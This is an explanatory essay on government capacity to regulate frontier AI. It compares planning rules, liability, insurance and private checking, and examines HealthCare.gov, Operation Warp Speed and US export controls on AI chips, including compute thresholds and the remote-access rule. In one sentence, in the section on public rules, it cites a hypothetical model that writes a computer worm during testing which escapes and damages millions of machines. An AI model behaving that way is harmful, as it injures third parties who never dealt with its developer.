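# Can governments regulate complex AI? Public rules compared with private and open safety tools

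## What a government needs in order to write and enforce a technical rule

Public regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a government body makes and enforces binding rules on AI systems. Many of these rules concern a small number of very capable systems, which the companies that build them usually understand better than any official does. Governments have had the same problem regulating chemical plants, banks and slaughterhouses whose managers knew more than the inspectors. They have tried hiring their own experts, making firms document their own precautions, licensing outside checkers, and leaving the matter to the courts. In some fields, private companies or volunteers have built tools that do part of a regulator's job without any rule.

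To enforce a law that limits what a company may do with a large cluster of AI chips, a government needs to establish who can count the chips, who knows what they are running, and who can stop them.

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. A cluster is a group of these chips, often thousands, linked by fast networking so they can work on one job, usually in a data centre. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Developers first train a frontier model on a vast body of data, including much of the text on the internet,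 and then strengthen it with further training (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*).

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40% of that speed, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or about 1 × 10^25 in 30 days. An inspector who has counted the chips can therefore estimate how much computation the cluster could perform, but not how much it actually performed. Governments regulate both capacity and use. US export controls rate chips partly by total processing performance (speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers), while some other laws set thresholds on the compute used to train a model.

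The owner of a computing cluster can count its chips from purchase records, but a government has to get the number from the owner, the seller, or an inspector with a right to enter the building. Finding out what the chips are running is harder, especially if a developer rents them from a cloud company, which may be able to see how heavily the chips are used but not what they are computing. Even the developer cannot fully predict how the finished model will behave. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) treats this gap between what a designer intends and what a system does as the source of the whole governance problem. Stopping the job requires either someone at the controls or an order that the operator will obey.

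### Capacity and will

*Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025), a paper about São Paulo, defines state capacity as the competencies, resources and institutional structures that let a state make, carry out and evaluate policy. For a technical rule, splitting capacity into skilled staff, money, legal power and information is useful because a government can have three of these and still fail for lack of the fourth. For example, an agency may know how many chips a company owns and employ engineers who could read the company's logs, but it can't compel the company to hand over the logs if no statute gives it that power.

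In its scheme for grading countries' AI laws, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) likewise marks an oversight body's legal authority and independence separately from its funding, staffing and expertise. It also has a mark for coordination between agencies. Full marks for authority require broad powers of investigation and direct enforcement.

There is plenty of evidence that governments are short of skilled staff. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 2025 warning of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States, along with pay too low to recruit or retain specialists. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same worry about the European Union, where the central AI Office and the member states' authorities all have to hire in one of the most competitive labour markets. The engineers exist but work elsewhere, at least partly because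 governments lack the money to hire them or the legal freedom to pay above the civil-service scale.

Some rules need much less government capacity than others. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), an interview study of AI policy in US states, compares an inventory, in which agencies list the AI systems they use, with a complaint process for people harmed by those systems. The inventory fits into an existing office's reporting routine, and a governor can order it without a new statute. The complaint process needs new staff, legal standing, and a statute that can survive a court challenge. One interviewee said that officials had paced some commitments to match the available staff, who could not have managed more.

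Political will is separate from capacity. A government may have everything it needs to enforce a rule and decide not to, out of concern for growth or under pressure from industry. It may also pass a law it cannot enforce because passing it looks good. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a government lacks will or capacity, and *Between Niti and Nyaya* allows that capacity limits, growth politics and industry influence can all be at work together. The distinction still matters when proposing a remedy, because an agency without technical staff cannot interpret a training log even if its minister supports the inspection, and higher salaries will not help if the minister opposes it.

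### Four ways to write the rule

The capacity a government needs depends heavily on what it asks firms to do. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. The government can prescribe the method, such as by requiring a particular kind of secure hardware wherever a company stores a frontier model. It can prescribe the result, such as by forbidding the release of any model that can write working cyberattacks in a specified test. Or it can step in at the planning stage and require the company to work out for itself what could go wrong, write down its controls, and keep records, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

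The main example is meat inspection. For decades, inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the department told meat and poultry firms to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each firm charts its process from the moment food enters the plant and identifies the hazards at every stage. It picks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each, and decides how often to check. If a reading breaks the limit, the firm has to find the cause, fix it and keep the affected product off the market. Firms don't need advance approval for the plan, but inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

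Some other planning rules require more of firms, and some require much less. After the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent chemical accidents. A 1992 federal rule made firms analyse the hazards of each process, certify their operating procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner must certify. The firm does not have to follow the plan, and the public cannot read it.

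Coglianese and Lazer choose among the types of rule by asking whether the government can measure the result at a reasonable cost, and whether the regulated firms are alike, both across the industry and over time. If the result is measurable, a rule about results works well, because each firm can look for the cheapest way to comply. If the firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can find a good method once and prescribe it to everyone. When neither condition holds, the government has reason to make firms plan instead, because a prescribed method would suit some firms badly and soon go out of date, and nobody could check whether firms had achieved a prescribed result.

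Frontier AI mostly falls into this last category. There are few developers, but their methods change from year to year, and no instrument measures how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster. Compute is a partial exception. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a regulator may measure an input if it predicts the output well enough. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what the plant burns. A compute threshold likewise uses the amount of calculation as a proxy for the model's danger. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but it is unclear how closely it tracks danger, and the link weakens whenever developers learn to get more out of the same compute.

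A planning rule appeals to a government short of experts because it leaves the decisions to the people who know most. But somebody still has to judge whether the plan is any good, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that what counts as good management is ambiguous. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) recounts that the Basel II rules on bank capital required international banks to disclose their internal risk models and demonstrate compliance. Regulators had the authority and the documents but lacked the technical ability to tell whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible in the financial crisis of 2008. A regulator of AI developers could likewise end up with safety plans it cannot assess.

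A government can also license others to do the checking. In what Hadfield and Clark call regulatory markets, the government sets the outcomes it wants, licensed private regulators compete for the work, and companies must hire one. The government then has to audit the regulators well, which may or may not be easier than auditing the developers.

### Rules or lawsuits

All of these rules apply before anyone gets hurt. Liability applies afterwards, when the injured party sues under tort law and the court makes the injurer pay. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) uses simple algebra to show why this is attractive to a government that knows little. Let x be what a firm spends on care, and p(x) the probability of an accident that does harm h. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. If the firm must pay h whenever an accident happens (strict liability), its own expected cost is also x +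 p(x)h. The firm therefore chooses the level of care that minimizes the expected cost to society, and no official has to work out what that level is. Under the more common negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took too little care, so the court must know how much care was enough.

The result depends on the firm paying for the full harm, h. Suppose a $3 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, so it is well worth buying. But a firm with only $100 billion to lose would save just $500 million in expected damages, or $250 million if victims could sue successfully only half the time, so it would not buy the precaution.

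Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with regulation by four tests: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that societies have mostly chosen sensibly between the two, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

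The tests give mixed results for a frontier AI developer. The developer knows much more than any agency, which favours liability, because the party that understands the risk can then choose the precautions and pay damages if it chooses badly. But Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of a lawsuit discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since what they find may count against them in court, and society relies on those same developers to find the risks.

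Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation to liability, at least for the worst cases. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that damages cannot deter a harm larger than the company's resources, and that judges sometimes cap liability they consider enormous. Compulsory insurance is one remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how premiums that reflect risk would charge the developer for expected losses each year, before any disaster. The insurance has to be compulsory because a developer that could never pay the full damages has little reason to buy it voluntarily. But full cover weakens the incentive to take care unless the insurer can tell how careful the developer is, and for that the insurer needs the same engineers that the government could not hire.

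It is also doubtful that anyone would sue. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that some harms, such as election interference, do not fit the categories of injury and property damage that courts are used to. The textbook remedy for missed lawsuits is to raise the damages, so that if only one case in ten reaches judgment, the company is charged ten times the harm. For large harms, that amount would again exceed what the company can pay.

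Running costs are harder to compare. The liability system spends money only after harm has occurred, while a regulator needs a budget every year. But Shavell reports estimates that each dollar a victim receives through the courts costs a dollar or more in administration, and a final judgment can take years or even decades. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a regulator would have few to visit, which should keep its costs down.

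Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they would use tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to supplement it later. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem". Which tool works better seems to depend largely on the size of the harm. A lawsuit can deal with an emptied bank account if the victim can trace the cause, but damages cannot properly deter an accident that would bankrupt the company several times over. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that the regulator has too little information and that injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay, and finds that using both tools together is generally better than using either alone.

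### The case for private checking and the case for public rules

Private governance covers rules, checks and certificates from non-government bodies, with or without a licence from the state. The best general argument for it starts from where the knowledge is. Industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to a Stanford University report that Ramakrishnan cites. Private bodies can pay what such people cost, and they can change a test without waiting for a legislature. Hadfield and Clark also expect competition between private regulators to draw investment into new checking technology, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the developers such a scheme would cover.)

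John Nay and Troy Paredes, both of Norm Ai, argue in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier* that agencies should bring in AI engineers to work beside their lawyers. This would narrow the skill gap but do less to speed up rule changes, because an agency with excellent engineers still has to follow the procedures for changing a rule.

The argument for public rules starts with the people a company can harm who are not its customers. A food company that makes its customers ill will lose them, so it has its own reasons to be careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a developer whose model writes a computer worm during testing; the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines may never have bought anything from the developer, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Private checkers who answer only to the developer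 and its customers will tend to give too little weight to such people.

Conflicts of interest add to the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* draws on research showing that the expertise firms offer regulators is mixed with self-interest. An agency that depends on firms for its information may come to share their views, which is called regulatory capture. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that many courts across many states are harder to lobby than one central agency. Public rule-making, however, usually leaves a record that opponents can read and challenge, while a contract between a developer and its auditor may not.

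A government also needs the power to compel companies to comply. A private body can inspect only the companies that let it in, and the least careful companies have the least reason to do so. Proposals for private governance often rely on public power to get around this. To encourage developers to join, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participants from tort suits over users' misuse of their models, which only the state can do.

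The last argument for public regulation is that deciding how much risk to jobs, health or political stability to accept for a given gain in efficiency is a value judgment. Experts can estimate how often a model will fail, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how many failures other people should accept. Although Hadfield and Clark are interested in private regulators, they want accountable public institutions to make that decision. They describe a "technical deficit" in government and a "democratic deficit" in industry standards.

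### Owned tools and open tools

A tool from outside government may be private or open. A company owns a private tool and decides who may see how it works, what it costs and when support ends. An open tool is software or a technical standard that anyone may inspect, use and change without permission.

The difference would matter to a regulator enforcing the law on clusters with, for example, a program that records how much compute each job uses. If the chip maker owns the program, the regulator gets a finished product from the people who know the hardware best, but has to trust much of what it is told by a company that earns its money selling chips to the firms under inspection. If the program is open, the regulator's engineers can read every line, and so can the regulated firms and foreign governments. This makes it easier for parties who distrust one another to accept the same readings,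 but also easier for a cheat to look for weaknesses in the program.

A government that uses an open program avoids the licence fee but still has to pay engineers. If nobody at the agency can read the code, the agency benefits from its being open only if competent outsiders read it and publish what they find. Somebody also has to pay for repairs when the hardware changes. Whether the program is open or proprietary, the government can't install it on a cluster against the owner's wishes without a statute, so it needs either that statute or an owner with a reason to agree.

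## HealthCare.gov, Operation Warp Speed and the record of public technical programmes

An agency needs technical staff, and managers who listen to them, to read the code of an inspection tool or judge an AI developer's safety plan. People who doubt that governments can manage this often cite HealthCare.gov, the US health-insurance website that failed on its first day in 2013, while more hopeful people cite Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that helped bring COVID-19 vaccines to Americans within a year. The same department was responsible for the website and shared responsibility for the vaccine programme.

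### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 required every state to have a marketplace for private health insurance by January 1, 2014, and the federal government had to run one for any state that didn't build its own. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave this job to a small new office and then, in January 2011, to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the big public insurance programmes. The fullest account of what followed is HHS OIG (2017), for which the department's Office of Inspector General interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents.

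In 2010 a small team from HHS and the White House built an early version of HealthCare.gov, for browsing insurance plans, in three months for about $17 million, and it ran smoothly. Staff later said this early success may have led them to underestimate the full version, which had to check each applicant's identity, income and citizenship against other agencies' records, work out any subsidy, and send the enrolment to an insurer.

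CMS spread the work over 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to beSpacific's summary of an earlier inspector general's report. CGI Federal built the core system, QSSI built the login system and the hub that exchanged data with other agencies, and Terremark supplied the computing capacity. To save time, CMS placed most of the contracts under existing agreements, which limited bidding on the core system to 16 companies. Four bid, and CMS found only CGI Federal's proposal technically acceptable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Healthcare.gov* (2014) that CMS ordered the system before it knew how many states or people would use it, and agreed to pay the contractor's allowable costs even if the system was never finished.

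Nobody below the head of CMS was responsible for the whole HealthCare.gov project. The policy staff, the technical staff and the contract managers belonged to different divisions, and when HHS OIG asked which division had led the project, staff named four. The White House's chief information officer recommended appointing a single chief executive in late 2011. CMS gave the role to its chief operating officer in early 2013, but it never formally announced the appointment, and the officer kept a full set of other duties. Turnover made matters worse, with 30 of the policy office's 45 senior posts vacant at some point between 2011 and 2015.

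In January 2012 CMS also told its contractor CGI Federal to use an unconventional type of database, although the company had warned that few people at either organisation had experience with it. Staffing may have mattered more than the choice of database, since QSSI used the same one for the data hub, hired enough specialists, and did not report the same trouble.

CMS received 18 detailed written warnings about HealthCare.gov between July 2011 and July 2013. But one consultancy's harsh engineering reviews went only to technical staff, while another's management review went only to senior officials. The project's chief technician didn't know what the management review had found. As the problems grew, staff became reluctant to report them, partly because they still expected to succeed. When CMS leaders asked for a live demonstration a month before the launch, CGI Federal showed them still images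 of the software.

The components arrived too late for a full end-to-end test, which simulates a customer using the whole system. Security testing was also incomplete, so the head of CMS signed a six-month interim authorisation four days before the launch. A limited performance test that same week showed that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned, and CMS asked Terremark to double its capacity in 72 hours. Some staff believed that the law required them to open on October 1. HHS had chosen the date itself, yet CMS leaders never formally discussed a delay.

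On October 1, 2013, HealthCare.gov had 250,000 simultaneous users, five times the expected number, and outages began within two hours. The login system jammed first, which hid worse faults behind it from the engineers trying to fix the site. Six people managed to apply and select a plan that day.

### What the repair team changed

Three weeks later HHS appointed a new manager, and the US chief technology officer recruited several engineers and executives from leading technology firms. They found that nobody had an overall view of whether the site was working, and one of them recalled often learning about outages from CNN. CMS bought monitoring tools and moved the scattered teams into one operations centre. It also hired QSSI as systems integrator, to coordinate everyone else's technical work. CMS had believed it was filling that role itself. Managers assigned engineers to tasks by skill,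 regardless of employer. The team decided to fix the existing code instead of starting again. One operation was querying the database more than 100 times when it needed only one or two queries.

The site was working 42% of the time in early November and over 90% by the end of the month. By the close of enrolment in March 2014, 5.4 million people had selected a plan. CMS and its contractors were also adding staff and computing capacity throughout, so the newcomers do not deserve all the credit. The repaired site also faced less demand than at launch. It could handle about 35,000 simultaneous users, with a waiting page for the overflow, and it drew about 49,000 on the last day to enrol for January coverage, a fifth of the number that arrived on October 1.

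GAO blamed the failure of HealthCare.gov's launch on poor planning and oversight. Spending commitments for the core system rose from $56 million to more than $209 million between September 2011 and February 2014, mainly because CMS kept changing its requirements. CMS paid CGI Federal $12.5 million in fees and withheld only about $267,000. HHS OIG considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical mistake. It had earlier recommended that CMS consider using a lead systems integrator for complex projects (Federal Times, 2015).

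The largest gap in the HealthCare.gov project seems to have been that no one both understood the warnings and had the authority to act on them. The warnings were specific and in writing, and the website was the president's top priority, so lack of information or political will doesn't explain much of what went wrong. Money was a real problem early on, when CMS did not know how much Congress would provide.

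### Operation Warp Speed

HHS and the Department of Defense announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. The goal was 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, who had run GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine division, became chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, an Army logistics commander, became chief operating officer. Before accepting, Slaoui asked officials, "Is this empowered 100%?", according to an interview republished by 1619 Education. *Maintaining Warp Speed* describes a central structure in which each product had its own leader, who could move it to the next stage and release the money quickly.

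This was nearly the opposite of the arrangement at CMS, and it reduced accountability. Slaoui worked as a contractor, and KFF Health News reported that Democrats and the campaign group Public Citizen objected, saying that someone with so much authority should count as a government employee.

Vaccine companies normally wait for good trial results before they pay for large-scale production, because a failed candidate leaves them with worthless stock. Under Warp Speed, they started it while the trials were still running. The candidates still went through phased human trials, so most of the extra risk was financial, and the government took on much of it.

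The government also backed several vaccine candidates at once. Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes a journal article by Slaoui and a colleague, which says the original plan was to have two candidates for each of four types of vaccine technology. The government ended up supporting six companies using three types. If, for example, each candidate had a 30% chance of success and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of the six would succeed would be 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. The true figure would be lower because two vaccines of the same type may well fail for the same reason, so it made sense to support different types.

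The two companies' contracts divided the risk differently. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that Pfizer agreed in July 2020 to supply 100 million doses at $19.50 each, but would receive nothing until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised the vaccine and the doses had arrived. Moderna, a smaller company, received $430 million for trials and development in April. In August it agreed to supply 100 million doses at $12.25 each, with a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021. The government paid Moderna as it reached production milestones, whether or not authorisation followed, but could cancel the contract if the company failed to obtain it.

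The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, 2020, Moderna's a week later, and Janssen's on February 27, 2021. The other three companies had not applied for authorisation by late March. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the eventual total of vaccine purchase orders at $29.2 billion.

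Production was slower than promised. Slaoui had forecast a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) counts 63.7 million doses released by January 31. Distribution also began badly, and some state officials were unsure how many doses they would receive or when.

It is hard to say how much of the success was due to Operation Warp Speed. Pfizer, which made the first authorised vaccine, took no development money under the programme, although it had a guaranteed buyer. The underlying science was older, and some of it was publicly funded. In 2013 the Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its vaccine technology. One modelling study, cited in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, estimates that COVID-19 vaccines averted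 14–20 million deaths worldwide in their first year, but that figure includes vaccines that Warp Speed never supported.

Operation Warp Speed also had a simpler task than CMS. Its officials could define what they wanted in a sentence (a dose that the FDA would authorise) and leave the design to companies that already had the technology. CMS kept changing the specification of a system that nobody had built before. Warp Speed did noticeably worse where it had to coordinate dozens of state and local governments, as CMS had.

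### Evidence from larger samples

Both programmes are famous because of how they turned out, so they are a poor guide to how public projects usually go. The press and Congress investigate a failed government website at length, but a government system that works gets little attention, and a company can often write off a failed project quietly. Some private failures do become public, such as a software project that the clothing company Levi Strauss began in 2003 with a budget of about $5 million, which led to a $192.5 million charge against its earnings.

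For *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) collected data on 1,471 large IT projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six had an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. These averages imply that the other five-sixths came in slightly under budget overall. The core system of HealthCare.gov cost nearly four times the amount initially committed, which places it among the projects with very large overruns, although some of the increase paid for added work.

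Flyvbjerg and Budzier found little difference between public and private projects. This is weak evidence against the idea that governments are uniquely bad at software. About 92% of the sample came from public agencies, which leaves roughly 120 other projects, and the companies that agreed to share their records may not be typical. The two sectors also take on different projects. CMS, unlike a company, could not turn away customers who were difficult to serve.

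Comparing one government office with another avoids some of these problems. In *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2023), Liscow, Nober and Slattery surveyed state highway officials and road contractors across the United States, and matched the answers to the costs of road-resurfacing projects. Resurfacing suits this comparison because the job is much the same everywhere. They found higher costs where the state's transport department had less capacity and where fewer companies competed for the work. Costs per lane-mile were nearly 20% higher where states relied more heavily on consultants, and each additional bidder was associated with costs about 8% lower.

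These correlations fit the view that understaffing raises costs, but they can't rule out other explanations. A state with difficult roads or a troubled budget might have both high costs and too few staff, and a department might hire consultants because its projects are already hard.

Decarolis, Giuffrida, Iossa and colleagues (2020) come closer to showing cause and effect in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*. They measured the competence of US federal offices from a survey of government employees and linked it to records of the contracts those offices managed. Because the best offices might receive the easiest contracts, they used the deaths of certain types of employee, which change an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in competence cut delays by about 23% and cost overruns by about 29%,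 and halved the number of renegotiations.

The method assumes that a death affects contracts only through the office's competence. A death might also affect them through grief or disruption, though some of that could reasonably count as lost competence, especially since cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the effect. The contracts covered ordinary services and building works, so the effect may differ in size for frontier technology. Even so, this is the best evidence here that the skill of public officials changes results when private companies do the work.

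### Why agencies lack technical skill

Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer who helped found the US Digital Service, argues in *Recoding America* (2023) that the shortage comes from how government thinks about technology. High-status officials make policy, and the people who implement it are at the bottom of the hierarchy. For decades agencies have treated software as something to buy, so their own staff learn to manage contracts and follow procedures. Requirements accumulate as policy moves down the hierarchy, and the implementers lack both the standing and the knowledge to object to foolish ones. One technology manager told Pahlka that the team would build a concrete boat if asked to.

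Pahlka's account implies that higher salaries would help less than one might expect, because skilled engineers in an agency where they cannot challenge flawed requirements would still have to build to them. HealthCare.gov fits this account well, since CMS spent so long on policy that it left too little time for the software, and technical staff waited for decisions that kept changing. But Pahlka argues from cases, many of which she encountered while working on troubled projects, and her account explains CMS's failures better than those of CGI Federal, a private company with many engineers that also performed badly.

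The US government tried to build its own technical skills. In 2014 it set up 18F and the US Digital Service. 18F, a team in the General Services Administration, built software for other agencies and helped them with software purchases. The US Digital Service was a White House unit that grew out of the HealthCare.gov rescue. Both recruited engineers from industry, often for a few years at a time.

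Neither the US Digital Service nor 18F survived 2025 in its original form. On January 20 President Trump signed an order renaming the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and making it the home of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk. The order also created a temporary DOGE organisation inside the renamed unit, with an end date of July 4, 2026. The new leadership dismissed about 40 of the unit's staff in February, and another 21 resigned together later that month, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems. The General Services Administration closed 18F on March 1, calling it non-critical. In December the administration announced a rough replacement, the US Tech Force, which planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms.

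The government had found people with the right skills who would work for civil-service pay, and then decided not to keep them. An AI regulator that relies on a few dozen specialists could lose its expertise just as quickly after an election, unless a statute protects the office and its budget.

### From running programmes to regulating

These programmes offer limited evidence about regulation, because a regulator of AI developers would not have to build a model, meet a launch date or keep a website running under heavy load. Many of the failures at CMS could not happen in an inspectorate. Warp Speed, likewise, does not show that a government able to buy vaccines can write good rules for the companies that make them.

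AI regulators, like CMS, would need to be able to judge what experts tell them. CMS hired outside reviewers who were right, but it couldn't turn their findings into a decision, and it accepted pictures of software as evidence of progress. A regulator reading a developer's safety plan could make both mistakes. An independent regulator might have one advantage over CMS, which badly wanted the project to launch on time and chose not to withhold fees for fear of missing the date. The regulator should have less reason to hope that everything is fine, though a government eager for AI investment may have plenty of reason to.

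The FDA also did its job as a regulator during Warp Speed. It told companies what evidence it would require, including at least one well-designed phase 3 trial, and then checked the results, but it did not develop the vaccines or run the trials itself. In Pfizer's trial, 8 people in the vaccinated group fell ill with COVID-19, against 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, giving an estimated efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or about 95%. The FDA needed expert staff to confirm that the trial was sound, but after that the main result was easy to interpret, and the company could not sell the vaccine without the agency's permission. A regulator of frontier AI would have to decide without a comparable measure of the danger and, in many places, without the power to block a release.

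A government regulating AI would also need access to the companies developing it. In Operation Warp Speed, five of the six vaccine companies had accepted public money for development, and they let government officials into their factories to watch production and spot problems early. Pfizer had not accepted development money, and its contract gave officials no right to observe production.

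## United States export controls on AI chips and data centres

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep Chinese companies from building large clusters of the best American-designed AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of these chips. It has more legal power over Nvidia than the vaccine officials had over Pfizer, because exporting a controlled chip without the required licence is illegal. But after a chip is sold legally in Singapore, someone can ship it to China or use it from China over the internet.

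### Total processing performance

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a score that anyone can calculate from a chip's data sheet. TPP, which BIS adopted in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest score applies.

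An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives about the same score (1,979 × 8). If the rule didn't multiply by bit length, a chip's score would depend heavily on which number format the rule specified.

TPP leaves out some things that affect how useful a chip is. Large training jobs also need fast links between chips. When a finished model writes an answer, it has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. A company that wants to keep selling in China can therefore reduce whatever the rule measures without reducing the chip's other capabilities.

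### The limits and the redesigned chips

The October 2022 limits covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. Nvidia slowed the chips' links to 400 gigabytes a second, kept most of their arithmetic speed, and legally sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

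In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition on the speed of links between chips, so that a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100. The H20 is fairly good for running a frontier model but weak for training one.

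BIS took a year to close the first gap. Better engineers might have warned it that link speed was easy to cut, so the failure was probably due in part to a lack of skill. But companies have a reason to design products that fall just below any fixed limit, and Nvidia had to find only one useful feature that the rule did not cover.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published a much broader system, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have divided the world into tiers with different licensing terms. It also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not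 enforce the rule and would replace it. The formal repeal came 18 months later, and until then companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers some sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The policy applies only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2023 limit. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the new limit just above it.

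In return, sellers must meet conditions, several of which Scott Alexander lists in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A chip maker must verify who its customers are, show that those customers verify theirs, and certify the physical security of the places where the chips will go. It must also send the chips to an outside laboratory to confirm that they are no more powerful than it reported. BIS has therefore handed part of the checking to private bodies. Laboratories can measure a chip's speed well but can't find out what the buyer does with it afterwards.

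The government had the skill to enforce the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and to keep refusing H200 sales in January 2026, but it chose not to because it put more weight on selling American technology abroad.

### The remote-access rule

Throughout these changes, a Chinese company could rent the chips that it was not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could install H100s and rent them to a customer in Beijing without breaking US export law.

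BIS changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the sender knows that the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Those companies' foreign subsidiaries count too. Licensing officers will decide case by case. Data centres that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

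Morrison Foerster and Wiley both give the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, added up across chips. An H100 scores 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. They would cost about $30 million at the $40,000 a chip that Alexander quotes. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, they would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what 10,000 H100s could do. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 would reach the threshold.

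The threshold is therefore low for a rule meant to stop the training of advanced models, which gives BIS some margin for error. However, it applies to the rate of computing, not the total. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets far more computation than one that rents 1,000 for a month, but only the second exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. BIS counts data centres together if their networks let them share work as a unified whole, so an inspector would have to examine the network to know whether two buildings count as one.

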